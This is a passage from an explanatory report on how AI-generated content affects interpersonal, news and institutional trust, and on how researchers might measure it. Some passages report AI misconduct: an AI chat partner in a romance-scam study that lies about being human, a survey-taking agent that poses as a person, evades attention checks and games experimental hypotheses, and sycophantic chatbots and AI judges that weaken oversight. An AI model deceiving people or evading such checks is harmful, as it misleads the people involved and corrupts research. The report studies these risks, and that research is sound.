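| AI wrote some, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| AI wrote some, and participants guessed which before rating | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Participants preferred the AI-looking profiles until they heard that AI was involved. These profiles then lost 3.1 to 5.0 points (about 0.19 to 0.30 SD) relative to the human-looking ones. Jakesch and colleagues call this the replicant effect.

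The group without labels is closest to ordinary life. In that group, trust in AI-looking profiles fell by less than a point, while trust in human-looking ones rose by about two points, although that rise could be chance. Average trust in all the hosts was no lower than in the group that had not been told about AI. Suspecting AI seems to have led people to shift trust from some hosts to others, much as labels on AI-made pictures slightly raised belief in unlabelled ones. Overall trust was lower only among people who had to guess before giving their ratings, and that difference is also small enough to be chance.

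This experiment dates from 2019, when few participants can have read much AI-written text or used AI to write their own messages.

### Suspicion and actual use in conversation

People can learn more about someone from a conversation than from a profile. For *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy question in a chat app. They randomly gave some participants "smart replies", short answers suggested by a Google tool, which they could send with a click. Participants with the tool used it for about one message in seven. Afterwards, everyone rated their partner and guessed how often the partner had used the suggestions.

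People who thought their partner had used more smart replies rated that partner as less cooperative and felt less close to them. But actually using smart replies made people seem more cooperative and likeable, an effect the researchers could estimate because they randomly assigned who had the tool.

This is probably because Google's suggestions were cheerful. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, the researchers supplied either positive or negative suggestions. Negative suggestions made the conversation about 0.35 SD gloomier than positive ones did.

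The harm from suspecting a partner of using AI is less certain than the benefit from using it, because the researchers did not randomly assign suspicion, and a curt partner may have seemed both unfriendly and robotic. The AI messages were also canned phrases like "Sounds good!", and a whole love letter written by a chatbot might leave a different impression.

People's guesses about AI use were also inaccurate. The correlation between guessed and actual use was only 0.22, so actual use explained about 5% of the variation in guesses. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reviews other research in which most people could not reliably tell AI writing from human writing and relied on misleading signs, such as wordiness.

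Suspicion of AI use can hurt people who write their own messages. Suppose AI wrote 30 of 100 cover letters, and a manager suspects half of those and 40% of the other 70. She suspects 15 applicants who used AI and 28 who did not, so she is wrong about two-thirds of the time when she suspects someone. Any trust she withdraws from those 28 is spillover. Authors on Amazon face a similar risk. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that readers can suspect any title there because they have no way to verify who wrote it.

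### Admitting to AI use

An honest writer who did use AI could say so, but that also costs trust. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, compared people who disclosed that they had used AI for a task with people who did not mention it. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, a summary from the researchers' university, puts the total at more than 5,000 participants and gives these examples:

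- Students trusted a professor 16% less if he used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the wording was gentler, such as a statement that a person had reviewed the AI's work. People who viewed technology favourably also trusted the discloser less, though the drop was smaller.

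In 2026, the same researchers examined the reasons more closely in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and they trusted him 0.46 SD less than the others did. Because the sample was small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87 SD. Those who saw the disclosure also thought the director less committed to his job and less authentic.

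A dismissal letter is an extreme case, since the recipient expects the sender to have put some effort into it. The researchers asked 130 other people about an acquaintance who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 54 saw nothing inappropriate in her telling them so. All these experiments also involve strangers or imagined people, whereas someone who has known a friend for twenty years has much better evidence of his character than one email.

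Another explanation, from *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), is that people treat a message with an AI label as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. A kind note then earns its sender less credit, and a reader may be right to discount it, because anyone can now produce one in seconds. Fallis similarly argues that video carries less information once anyone can fake it.

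Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when somebody else exposes a person's AI use than when the person discloses it. Staying silent therefore keeps more trust only if exposure is unlikely enough. If disclosure lowers trust by 18% and exposure lowers it by, say, 30%, silence is better on average unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. AI detectors are unreliable and most readers are bad at recognizing AI text, so many people will keep quiet, which gives readers who know this a reason to suspect everyone.

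The penalty may fade as using AI becomes normal. Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure causes alarm mainly because using AI still seems unusual, and participants in Jakesch and colleagues' first experiment did not penalise hosts when they thought every host had used AI. But nobody yet knows whether the penalty will fade, according to a University of Arizona article about the 2025 experiments.

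### What people do when AI might be involved

Most of these experiments asked for ratings, but Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 3,552 people play online games in which their choices affected other people. In some games, ChatGPT could make decisions for a player. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that people became less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew that AI was deciding for their partner, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

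That last result matters because people are usually unsure whether AI was used. It suggests that merely knowing others might use AI does little to change how people treat them, which fits the small effect among Jakesch and colleagues' participants who saw no labels. It also fits truth-default theory, in which people need a specific reason to become suspicious. But letting a machine decide how to treat someone is a bigger step than letting it polish an email, so the size of the reaction in these games probably does not carry over to ordinary messages.

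Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, also found that people's beliefs about who wrote a message mattered more than the text. Across two experiments, 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers online. In emotional conversations, participants felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one, but only when they thought the AI was human.

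The review *Human 2.0?* finds the same division in the wider research. People who imagine receiving an AI-written message usually react badly, but studies of real-time conversations have more mixed results. Polls and imagined scenarios may therefore exaggerate how much AI harms everyday relationships.

### Scams and cloned voices

Scammers can exploit people who don't realize they are messaging an AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studies romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an online relationship with someone before asking for money. Participants exchanged messages for seven days with a human partner and an AI partner, which was instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. One participant grew suspicious because her partner was so kind, and asked whether he was using AI. The AI replied that it was typing between work projects. She believed this, and said afterwards, "I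 can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

Once participants learned that one partner was an AI, they recalled signs they had overlooked. The researchers attribute this mostly to hindsight. People who come away convinced they could spot the next fake may be no safer than before, while those who realise they can't have a reason to distrust any stranger who contacts them online.

Cloned voices could have a similar effect on phone calls. As scammers clone voices more often, a parent should be less sure that a frightened call asking for money in her child's voice is really from her child.

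She should trust unexpected calls less, but she has no reason to trust her child any less, because she can hang up and ring the child's own number. Her caution becomes spillover if she stops answering unknown numbers and misses a real call from a hospital.

Official figures for money lost to scams cannot show how much AI has lowered trust between people. They measure harm, and the total can rise because scammers take more from each victim, even if the number of victims stays the same. Romance scams and fraudulent calls also existed before generative AI, so only the extra scams that AI makes possible, or the extra harm they do, could contribute to a decline in trust caused by AI. To measure that decline, researchers would need to ask people how much they trust strangers before and after a scam, and compare them with similar people who had not been scammed.

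### From one message to people in general

There is good evidence that suspecting a message is AI-written can lower trust in its sender, but none of these experiments shows that it lowers trust in people in general. After participants had rated the hosts, Jakesch and colleagues asked them how much they trusted other people, but used the answers to predict the ratings instead of comparing them between groups. Their published data would allow that comparison, although ten profiles may be too few to affect participants' trust in people in general.

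Whether many such messages could lower general trust depends partly on where that trust comes from. Silver and colleagues say it comes partly from personal experience, and that events such as job loss and discrimination can damage it. If so, years of fake friends and AI-written apologies might gradually make people less trusting. Uslaner argues instead that general trust is a moral outlook people acquire early, mostly from their parents and a stable childhood. If he is right, adults will change how they read their email but not how they see other people, and any effect of AI should appear mainly in people growing up now.

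In Pew's panel, 73% of people gave the same answer five years apart, which fits Uslaner's view a little better. But about a quarter of the answers changed or were missing, and we can't tell from the panel whether AI contributed to the changes.

People's expectations about AI use may reduce their trust in others generally. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (2023) reports that people expect others to use AI in their messages more than they would themselves. Someone who believes this may conclude that other people are less sincere than she is, even if she has never caught anyone using AI. But expecting others to use AI does not necessarily stop people from relying on them, as shown by the players who behaved normally under uncertainty.

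AI-written messages could also have a small effect on general trust that the surveys have not detected. If they made one in 20 trusting Americans change their answer, the share who trust most people would fall from 34% to about 32%. The General Social Survey could not reliably distinguish a fall that small from chance. Pew's survey of 36,908 people has a margin of error of 0.8 points, so repeating it could detect the fall, though not its cause.

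## Why it is hard to say what caused the decline

Even a survey large enough to detect a small fall in trust would not show what caused it. Nobody can observe a world without synthetic content, so researchers would usually compare people who have encountered it with similar people who never have.

### No untouched group

When a change reaches some places before others, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing them. Suppose trust in news fell from 44% to 40% in countries that had generative AI, and from 44% to 42% in similar countries that did not. The 2-point fall in the countries without AI is roughly what would have happened anyway, so AI would account for the other 2 points of the 4-point fall. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if trust in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

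Generative AI spread so quickly that researchers have no unexposed group to compare with everyone else. Most of the world got chatbots and image generators within a few months, and people who never use these tools still see what others make with them. In April 2023, for example, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks because of a dispute between OpenAI and Italy's data protection regulator. Economists used the ban to study programmers' output, but it would be nearly useless for studying trust, because Italians could still see AI-made pictures and read articles about deepfakes.

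People who stay offline come closest to a group unexposed to synthetic content. However, they tend to be older and to get their news from television, so their trust could change differently from other people's for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Other causes with the same timing

A confounder is something else that affects trust and changes along with exposure to synthetic content, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and realistic video with speech became easy to make later that year, so any American poll that compares 2024 with 2026 covers both events. Over those two years, AP-NORC recorded swings of more than 20 points in each party's trust in information from federal agencies, far larger than the experiments on fakes suggest AI would cause.

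Attacks on the press and the shift of audiences to social media also overlap with the spread of AI. Researchers can adjust for a confounder if it varies separately from exposure to synthetic content. With data from dozens of countries, they could estimate the effect of a change of government by comparing countries that had one with countries that did not. But AI arrived nearly everywhere, so they would have few countries without it for a similar comparison.

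Adjusting for other possible causes can also remove part of the effect that researchers are trying to measure. Suppose trust fell by 3 points and the move to social media explains 1 of them. If some people moved because AI-made videos had made their feeds more entertaining, AI caused part of that 1-point drop, and an analyst who subtracts the whole point will underestimate AI's effect. Adjusting for attacks on the press raises the same problem, because AI has made it easier for politicians to attack the press by dismissing genuine footage as AI-made.

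News coverage of fakes also grows as fakes become more common. The effects of the fakes and the coverage both count towards the attributable decline, but an editor deciding how to cover deepfakes needs to know them separately. These effects may differ by institution. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports that in Thorson's experiments, stories about misinformation changed trust in different kinds of news but had no measurable effect on political trust.

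### What people saw and what they think they saw

Some people see far more synthetic content than others, so researchers could in principle compare heavy and light viewers within one country. But they can't measure exposure by asking people, because most people don't know how much they have seen.

In November 2023, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed 897 Canadian adults eight news items, each with a headline and a picture (*Echoes of Doubt*, 2025). Four were genuine, and four were false and made with AI. Participants did only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. The published results imply that they called roughly 56% of the AI-made items fake, but also roughly 52% of the genuine ones.

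Someone who judged a whole feed this way would greatly overestimate how many fakes she had seen. If 50 of 1,000 items were AI-made fakes, she would flag 28 of them along with 494 genuine items, for a total about ten times the true number. Real reports are probably less inflated, because people don't scrutinise everything in their feeds and because Tulin and colleagues chose items that were neither obviously true nor obviously false.

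Perceived exposure can also rise while actual exposure stays the same. Before judging the items, some of the Canadians watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Others watched a similar video about making AI art, or no video. The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, so people called about 56% of items fake instead of 52%. It did not make them better at telling fakes from genuine news. The art video had a slightly smaller effect that could be due to chance.

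That result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which makes chance differences look more meaningful. When Tulin and colleagues instead gave each person one score for their tendency to answer "fake", they found no clear difference between the groups.

### When distrust comes first

Suppose two people watch the same 20 clips, two of them AI-made. One trusts the news and suspects one clip, while the other distrusts it and suspects eight. In a survey, the less trusting person will report seeing more fakes, although both saw the same number and neither became more or less trusting. If many people respond this way, the survey will show a strong link between reported exposure to fakes and distrust, but the distrust will have caused the higher reports.

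Causation can also run in reverse, with people's existing attitudes shaping what they suspect is fake. Barari and colleagues found that partisans often take real scandal videos of their own side for fakes, which suggests that this does happen. When a survey asks people how many deepfakes they have seen, their answers therefore partly reflect what they already believe.

Browsing records show which sites people visited, but people may visit untrustworthy sites because they already distrust the media. For *"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* (2020), Guess, Lockett and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2018 and, with their consent, collected records of the websites they visited. People who had visited untrustworthy news sites had less trust in the media. The researchers also randomly assigned some participants to read a false article from such a site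 and others to read a neutral story about food. The false article made people more likely to believe its central claim but did not measurably change their feelings about the media.

Guess and colleagues suggest that people may read dubious sites because they already distrust the media. That would explain both results, but so would one article being too little exposure to have an effect. If the same is true of synthetic content, people who already distrust the news will spend more time where fakes circulate, and researchers who compare heavy and light viewers will wrongly attribute that earlier distrust to AI.

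### Opposite effects on the media and the government

A better design measures trust before and after exposure. Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation in action*, surveyed 3,000 Americans shortly before and after the November 2018 midterm elections. Of these, 227 agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the sites they visited between the two surveys. Nearly half of this group visited at least one site on a list of fake news publishers.

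The researchers then compared visitors with non-visitors of similar age, politics, news habits and initial trust. Visitors ended with about 5% less trust in the media but about 4% more trust in political institutions. Their trust in Congress was 8% higher.

The explanation is probably political. Most of the fake news sites leaned right, and Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. Strong liberals who visited the sites had less trust in political institutions than similar people who didn't, while moderates and conservatives who visited them had more. Under a Democratic government, the same articles might have had the opposite effect. Averaging trust across "institutions" could therefore hide two real effects that cancel each other out.

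Ognyanova and colleagues warn that other differences between the groups, or reverse causation, could explain their results. The estimated effect on trust in the media also depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Without them, each group's average confidence in the media was the same after the election as before, at 2.5 out of 5 for people who visited fake news sites and 2.2 for those who did not.

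People's own reports of seeing fake news also matched their browsing records only weakly. Participants whose browsers had visited the listed sites reported seeing fake news on social media more often than the rest, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. The two measures cover different things, since a person can see a false headline in her feed without clicking on it, but a survey using only one of them would put many people in the wrong group.

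### A worked example of amplification

Comparing groups is also the only way to find out whether synthetic content amplifies distrust. Suppose one group of people mostly trusts the news and another mostly does not, and researchers know who has been exposed to synthetic content:

| | Trust without exposure | Trust with exposure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting group | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
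| Distrustful group | 30% | 24% | −6 points |

Here, exposure causes distrust, because it lowers trust in both groups. It also amplifies existing distrust, because the distrustful group loses 4 points more than the trusting one.

Suppose exposure to synthetic content lowers trust by 6 points among distrustful people and by 2 points among everyone else. If each group is half the population, average trust falls by 4 points. If the distrustful group has grown to 70%, average trust falls by 4.8 points (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6). An earlier decline in trust that had nothing to do with AI can therefore make the effect of AI larger.

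Most polls measure trust only among people exposed to synthetic content, and can't show what their trust would have been without it. So if the gap in trust between two groups grows from 30 to 34 points, a pollster cannot tell whether synthetic content widened it.

Which group lost more trust can also depend on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting level. If trust had fallen from 60% to 54% in the trusting group and from 30% to 27% in the distrustful group, the trusting group would have lost six points and the distrustful group three, but each would have lost a tenth of its initial trust. In the table above, the distrustful group loses more by either measure.

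To show amplification, researchers need to measure trust before exposure and sort people by their answers. If they sort people afterwards, anyone the fakes made distrustful will be counted in the distrustful group and distort the comparison. Each group also needs some people who aren't exposed, preferably chosen at random, and the sample must be large. With the figures in the table, about 4,300 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of 4 points, but the same chance of detecting the 4-point difference between the groups would take about 17,000. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s experiment had that many participants, but nearly all of them already trusted the newspaper.

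### From one experiment to a whole country

Randomised experiments avoid confounders and reverse causation, but most test only one exposure, while a country's level of trust depends on many exposures over several years.

The missing information about how long effects last makes an enormous difference. Suppose each exposure lowers a person's trust by 0.05 SD, about what the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s readers lost after the AI quiz, and she has one exposure a week. If a share *r* of each loss remains a week later, her total loss eventually levels off at:

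long-run loss = 0.05 ÷ (1 − *r*) SD

The last column below shows how trust would change in a country where 40% of people trust the news, assuming that everyone has the same exposure and that trust follows a bell curve.

| Share of each loss left after a week (*r*) | Long-run loss | Share who trust the news |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 SD | 38% |
| 50% | 0.10 SD | 36% |
| 90% | 0.50 SD | 23% |
| 95% | 1.00 SD | 11% |

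An experiment that measures trust once, right after the first exposure, gives the same result in all four rows. The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the polls, so either the losses fade quickly or later exposures do less harm than the first. Both seem likely, but researchers would have to follow people for months to find out how much each matters.

Participants may also guess a study's purpose and give the answer they think the researchers want. For example, someone who reads a warning about deepfakes and is then asked about trust in the media can easily connect the two. This is probably a smaller problem than it sounds, since the political scientists Mummolo and Peterson found in 2019 that telling people the purpose of a survey experiment barely changed their answers.

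A harder problem is that the control group has usually heard about deepfakes already. If years of news stories have lowered everyone's trust by 5 points and one more warning makes no difference, an experiment that adds a warning will find no effect and miss the 5-point drop. This is partly why the newspaper team's null result in February 2026 is hard to interpret. Tulin and colleagues suspect that earlier warnings had affected even the Canadians who watched no video. That group leaned slightly towards calling items fake, but the lean was small enough to be due to chance.

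People also adapt as a technology becomes familiar. Canadians unfamiliar with generative AI had one-third higher odds of calling an item fake than those who knew about it. Suspicion may therefore fade with experience, although people who know about AI probably also differ in age and education.

Newspapers and politicians adapt as well. If fakes become common, editors may check pictures more carefully, and politicians may learn to dismiss real recordings as fake. An experiment that changes what a few thousand people see will not change how editors and politicians behave, so it leaves out these responses, whose effect on trust could be larger than the one it measures.

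### Respondents who may not be people

Polls and most experiments also depend on real people answering the questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete online surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. Each survey cost about 5 cents to complete, while a typical one pays $1.50. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents per poll could have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 US election, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each.

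Trust figures are less sensitive than a close race. If true trust is 33%, a share *f* of respondents are fake and a share *q* of the fakes express trust, the poll will show:

measured trust = (1 − *f*) × 33% + *f* × *q*

With 1% fake respondents, measured trust stays between 32.7% and 33.7% however they answer. With 16%, it would fall to about 28% if none of them expressed trust and rise to about 37% if 60% did. Fake respondents could therefore create an apparent decline in trust or hide a real one. Human cheats who rush through surveys for money tend to choose positive answers such as "yes" or "approve", according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, so they may make trust look higher than it is.

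AI agents taking part in experiments may also distort the results by answering in the way the researchers hope. Westwood gave his agent a well-known experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that is not a democracy. The agent guessed the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, and the effect in its answers was 22 points larger than in the original study. If 5% of participants were such agents, they would add about a point to the measured effect (0.05 × 22), which matters when the true effect of a fake on trust may be only a point or two.

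There is little evidence so far that AI agents have entered surveys in large numbers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. Prolific's software flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned bots, since modern chatbots did better than people on nearly all the study's quality measures.

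Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outside researchers test its software. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a false identity for months on a panel that checks its members' devices and past answers. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their argument is sound. Westwood showed that passing an attention check is no longer evidence of being human, though he did not test whether his agent could keep up a false identity on such a panel.

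Real people may also use chatbots to write their answers. In some paid online tasks with a lot of writing, nearly a third of workers report doing so, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. This is less of a problem for a trust question with four fixed answers than for one that asks people to explain their answers.

A recent British case shows how bad respondents can create a false trend. In 2025, the Bible Society, a Christian charity, reported a "quiet revival" in churchgoing. According to Daily Declaration, monthly attendance among people aged 18 to 24 had apparently risen from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024, but staff at the polling company YouGov had failed to switch on important quality checks. YouGov later said that some responses appeared to be fraudulent, according to *No revival in sight*, by the British research institute NatCen. NatCen found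 that church attendance was still below its pre-pandemic level. Nobody has shown that AI was involved, but a survey of trust with more fraud in later years can also show a change in opinion that never happened.

Pollsters have responded partly by changing how they recruit people. Pew mails invitations to randomly chosen home addresses, so nobody can sign up uninvited or open several accounts. Its panel members take fewer than two surveys a month and earn about $11 for each. Pew estimates that a person using AI to cheat could make about $22 a month from its panel, compared with perhaps $30,000 from surveys that anyone can join.

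Screening out bogus respondents is a weaker defence. Mercer found that it generally improves the data but that no single method does so reliably (*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, 2026). He tested attention checks, an automated screening service and matching against voter records in a survey of 11,114 American adults (*Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls*, 2026). Verasight, which sells surveys, recommends checking people's phones, locations and public records as well (*Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"*, 2025). A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research wants pollsters who use AI to disclose how many of their respondents were human (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, 2026).

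These defences don't help when a pollster invents the results. In August 2026, an organisation admitted that it had published fake polls as a "social experiment", and AAPOR (2026) noted that at least one news outlet and some poll-averaging websites had shared them. AAPOR condemned a second case in October. The firm responsible, Wedgewood Polls, had got its figures into several major polling averages, one of which later removed 17 of the firm's polls, according to Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers*.

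The most important polls on the decline in trust differ in how exposed they are to these risks. Pew and Gallup choose people at random, while the Reuters Institute recruits its samples online. There is no sign that fake respondents caused the 2026 fall in the Reuters Institute's global average, but that figure calls for a little more caution than Pew's and Gallup's.

### Designs that could identify an effect

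When a technology reaches some groups before others, researchers can compare those who have it with those who don't yet, but generative AI's release did not provide that comparison. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, and economists later used the differences in timing to estimate its effect on students' mental health. A platform could deliberately introduce an AI video tool, or labels for AI-made content, one region at a time. Researchers would then survey trust in every region before and after each launch.

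The comparison would be imperfect because videos spread between regions. If people in the regions still waiting for the tool saw half as many AI-made videos as everyone else, instead of none, the researchers would detect only about half of the effect.

Experiments that randomly vary people's feeds offer more control. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw for three months. In one experiment on Facebook, they removed reshared posts from participants' feeds. Participants then saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Other researchers have since used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's help.

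The equivalent test for synthetic content would remove AI-made items from the feeds of half the participants and compare the two groups' trust after several months. With trust near 35% and a single survey at the end, detecting a 3-point effect would take about 4,000 people in each group, and a 1-point effect about 36,000. The researchers would also need to identify the AI-made items. A filter based on platforms' own labels would leave many in place, because those labels missed many in Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit.

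Even an experiment that removed all synthetic content from what one group sees would not measure the full effect of that content on any decline in trust. People in both groups would still hear about deepfakes on television, and politicians could still dismiss real recordings as AI-made. The experiment would isolate the effect of seeing synthetic content, which nobody can currently separate from the effect of hearing about it.

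Panel studies that log what people see online are cheaper and can run for longer. Ognyanova and colleagues and Guess and colleagues both ran versions of this design in 2018, before generative AI was widely available. Neither study recorded what people saw in social media feeds, and Guess and colleagues had only limited data from phones. Only 8% of Ognyanova and colleagues' respondents agreed to install the browser extension used for tracking, and people who accept monitoring may be more trusting than those who refuse.

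Tulin and colleagues suggest asking people to donate their platform records, or using the access to platform data that researchers can get under the EU's Digital Services Act. Either method could show what appeared in a person's feed months earlier, but researchers would still have to identify which items were synthetic and match the records with the same person's answers about trust over several years. Pew's five-year panel has repeated answers but no record of what participants saw, while Ognyanova and colleagues had those records but followed people for only about a month.

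## What follows for people who use AI to check things

Researchers who want to find the synthetic items among millions of posts would need AI to do much of the sorting. This is a form of AI-assisted oversight, in which people use AI to check information, institutions or other AI systems. Three other cases are:

- A reader asks a chatbot whether a video of an explosion is real.
- A court or government agency uses AI to sort thousands of recordings and documents, and its staff look closely only at the ones the software picks out.
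- A reviewer uses one AI system to grade another's answers before a company releases it.

People who use AI to check things can't do the whole check themselves, so they must decide how far to rely on it. They will accept its mistakes if they rely on it too much and ignore correct warnings if they rely on it too little. The right amount depends on how often the AI is right about the kind of item they are checking, which they seldom know.

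The reviewer may also miss errors because two AI systems can make the same mistakes. If each system is wrong about 10% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about 1% of the time. If half of their mistakes coincide, both will be wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer who assumed the mistakes were unrelated will miss five times as many errors as she expects. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

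### Relying on AI too much

People do take AI verdicts into account. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. They randomly assigned participants to four groups:

- One group saw the headlines with no assessment.
- One saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies news by its political leaning.
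- One saw the Ground News labels reversed, so that left-leaning news appeared to lean right.
- One saw ChatGPT's verdict, which was "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate".

Each headline also had a random number of likes, shares and comments, which made no clear difference to the ratings.

The title overstates the results. On average, the Ground News labels raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did. ChatGPT had the larger effect on people's willingness to share a headline. It also influenced liberals, moderates and conservatives about equally, while the Ground News labels were less persuasive to conservatives. The comparison is also uneven, because a label about political leaning is weak evidence of whether a headline is true.

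Headlines that ChatGPT called accurate got the highest ratings and those it called inaccurate got the lowest. Some of this gap would probably have existed without ChatGPT, since people may find the same headlines implausible on their own. Hoq and colleagues also did not test whether ChatGPT was right, so their experiment is evidence that people relied on it but cannot show that they relied on it too much.

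In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-Informed Crowds* (2022), Groh and colleagues asked people to judge whether a video was a deepfake, then showed them a detector's prediction and let them change their answer. The prediction made people more accurate on average, but often made them less accurate when it was wrong.

Outside experiments, trust in chatbots differs widely between people who use them for news and people who do not. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports the Reuters Institute's 2026 figures, in which 44% of these users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of the public overall. This gap does not mean that using a chatbot makes people trust it, because people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them.

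Whether 44% is too high depends on how accurate chatbots are. In a 2025 test coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is probably lower now. The Decoder warns that chatbots tend to agree with users. A reader who asks "This video is fake, isn't it?" may therefore get a less reliable answer than one who asks where it came from.

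Users could protect themselves by reading the original sources, but only 4% of people surveyed in 27 countries say they always or often click through to them from chatbots. Most of those surveyed don't get news from chatbots, so the figure understates the share of chatbot users who click through. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the institute's report, says that low use of chatbots largely explains the figure.

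About 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, and probably fewer than 40% of them regularly click through. The 40% figure assumes that everyone who clicks through regularly is a weekly user, but some may use chatbots less often, and people don't always remember or report their habits accurately. Among chatbot users who click through, 44% do so to verify facts and 43% to check the source. They are much more likely to give these reasons than people who click from search engines or social media.

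### Relying on AI too little

Many people tell pollsters they distrust AI, but they may still follow its advice. In a 2026 AP-NORC poll, 49% of Americans said they were not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots or AI search results was reliable. Yet daily use of chatbots had risen from 6% to 11% in two years, and daily use of AI search results from 7% to 15%.

There is little direct evidence on how often people reject an AI system's correct verdict about a fake. The best-known related research is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. It found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. The forecasts were about matters such as students' later success, so applying the finding to deepfake detectors is a guess.

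Real cases are hard to interpret because the right amount of trust is unknown. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. Jurors would be right to discount such a report because of a mistake ChatGPT made, but they would lose useful evidence if they ignored sound analysis only because the expert used AI.

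### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

Even an accurate detector can appear unreliable when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. An agency uses it on 10,000 recordings, of which 2% are fake:

- Of the 200 fakes, it flags 180 and misses 20.
- Of the 9,800 genuine recordings, it wrongly flags 490.

The detector has flagged 670 recordings, and the share that are really fake is:

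180 ÷ (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

The detector is useful even though nearly three in four of the recordings it flags are genuine. A flagged recording is about 13 times as likely to be fake as one chosen at random, and only about 0.2% of the unflagged recordings are fake. An official who ignored the detector because of its false alarms would be making a mistake, since her staff could use it to find 90% of the fakes by examining 670 recordings instead of 10,000.

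Treating every flag as proof would also be a mistake. If the agency rejected all 670 flagged recordings, it would make 510 mistakes (490 genuine recordings rejected and 20 fakes accepted). Without a detector, it would have made 200 mistakes, all of them accepted fakes. The detector is valuable only if someone checks what it flags, or if accepting a fake is much worse than rejecting a genuine recording.

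How much to trust a flag depends on how common fakes are in the material:

| Share of items that are fake | Flagged items that are fake | Unflagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 11% | 69% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

The 11% row matches the share of deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found when they searched social media for risky topics. A fact-checker working on such posts could reasonably trust a flag much more than a picture editor could with photographs from an established agency, even if both use the same software.

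Detectors tend to be very accurate on clean test data but fail on real-world fakes, according to CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*. If 2% of items were fake, and the detector above caught only 50% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of genuine items, just 6% of its flags would be correct.

Large platforms also have to deal with these errors. Meta will stop recommending realistic AI-made images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook if their creators have not disclosed the use of AI, according to *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations* (Puri, 2026). Creators can appeal if Meta has wrongly identified their work as AI-made. Appeals are a sensible safeguard, but a news picture that is recommended again a week later has already lost most of its audience.

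### Provenance records

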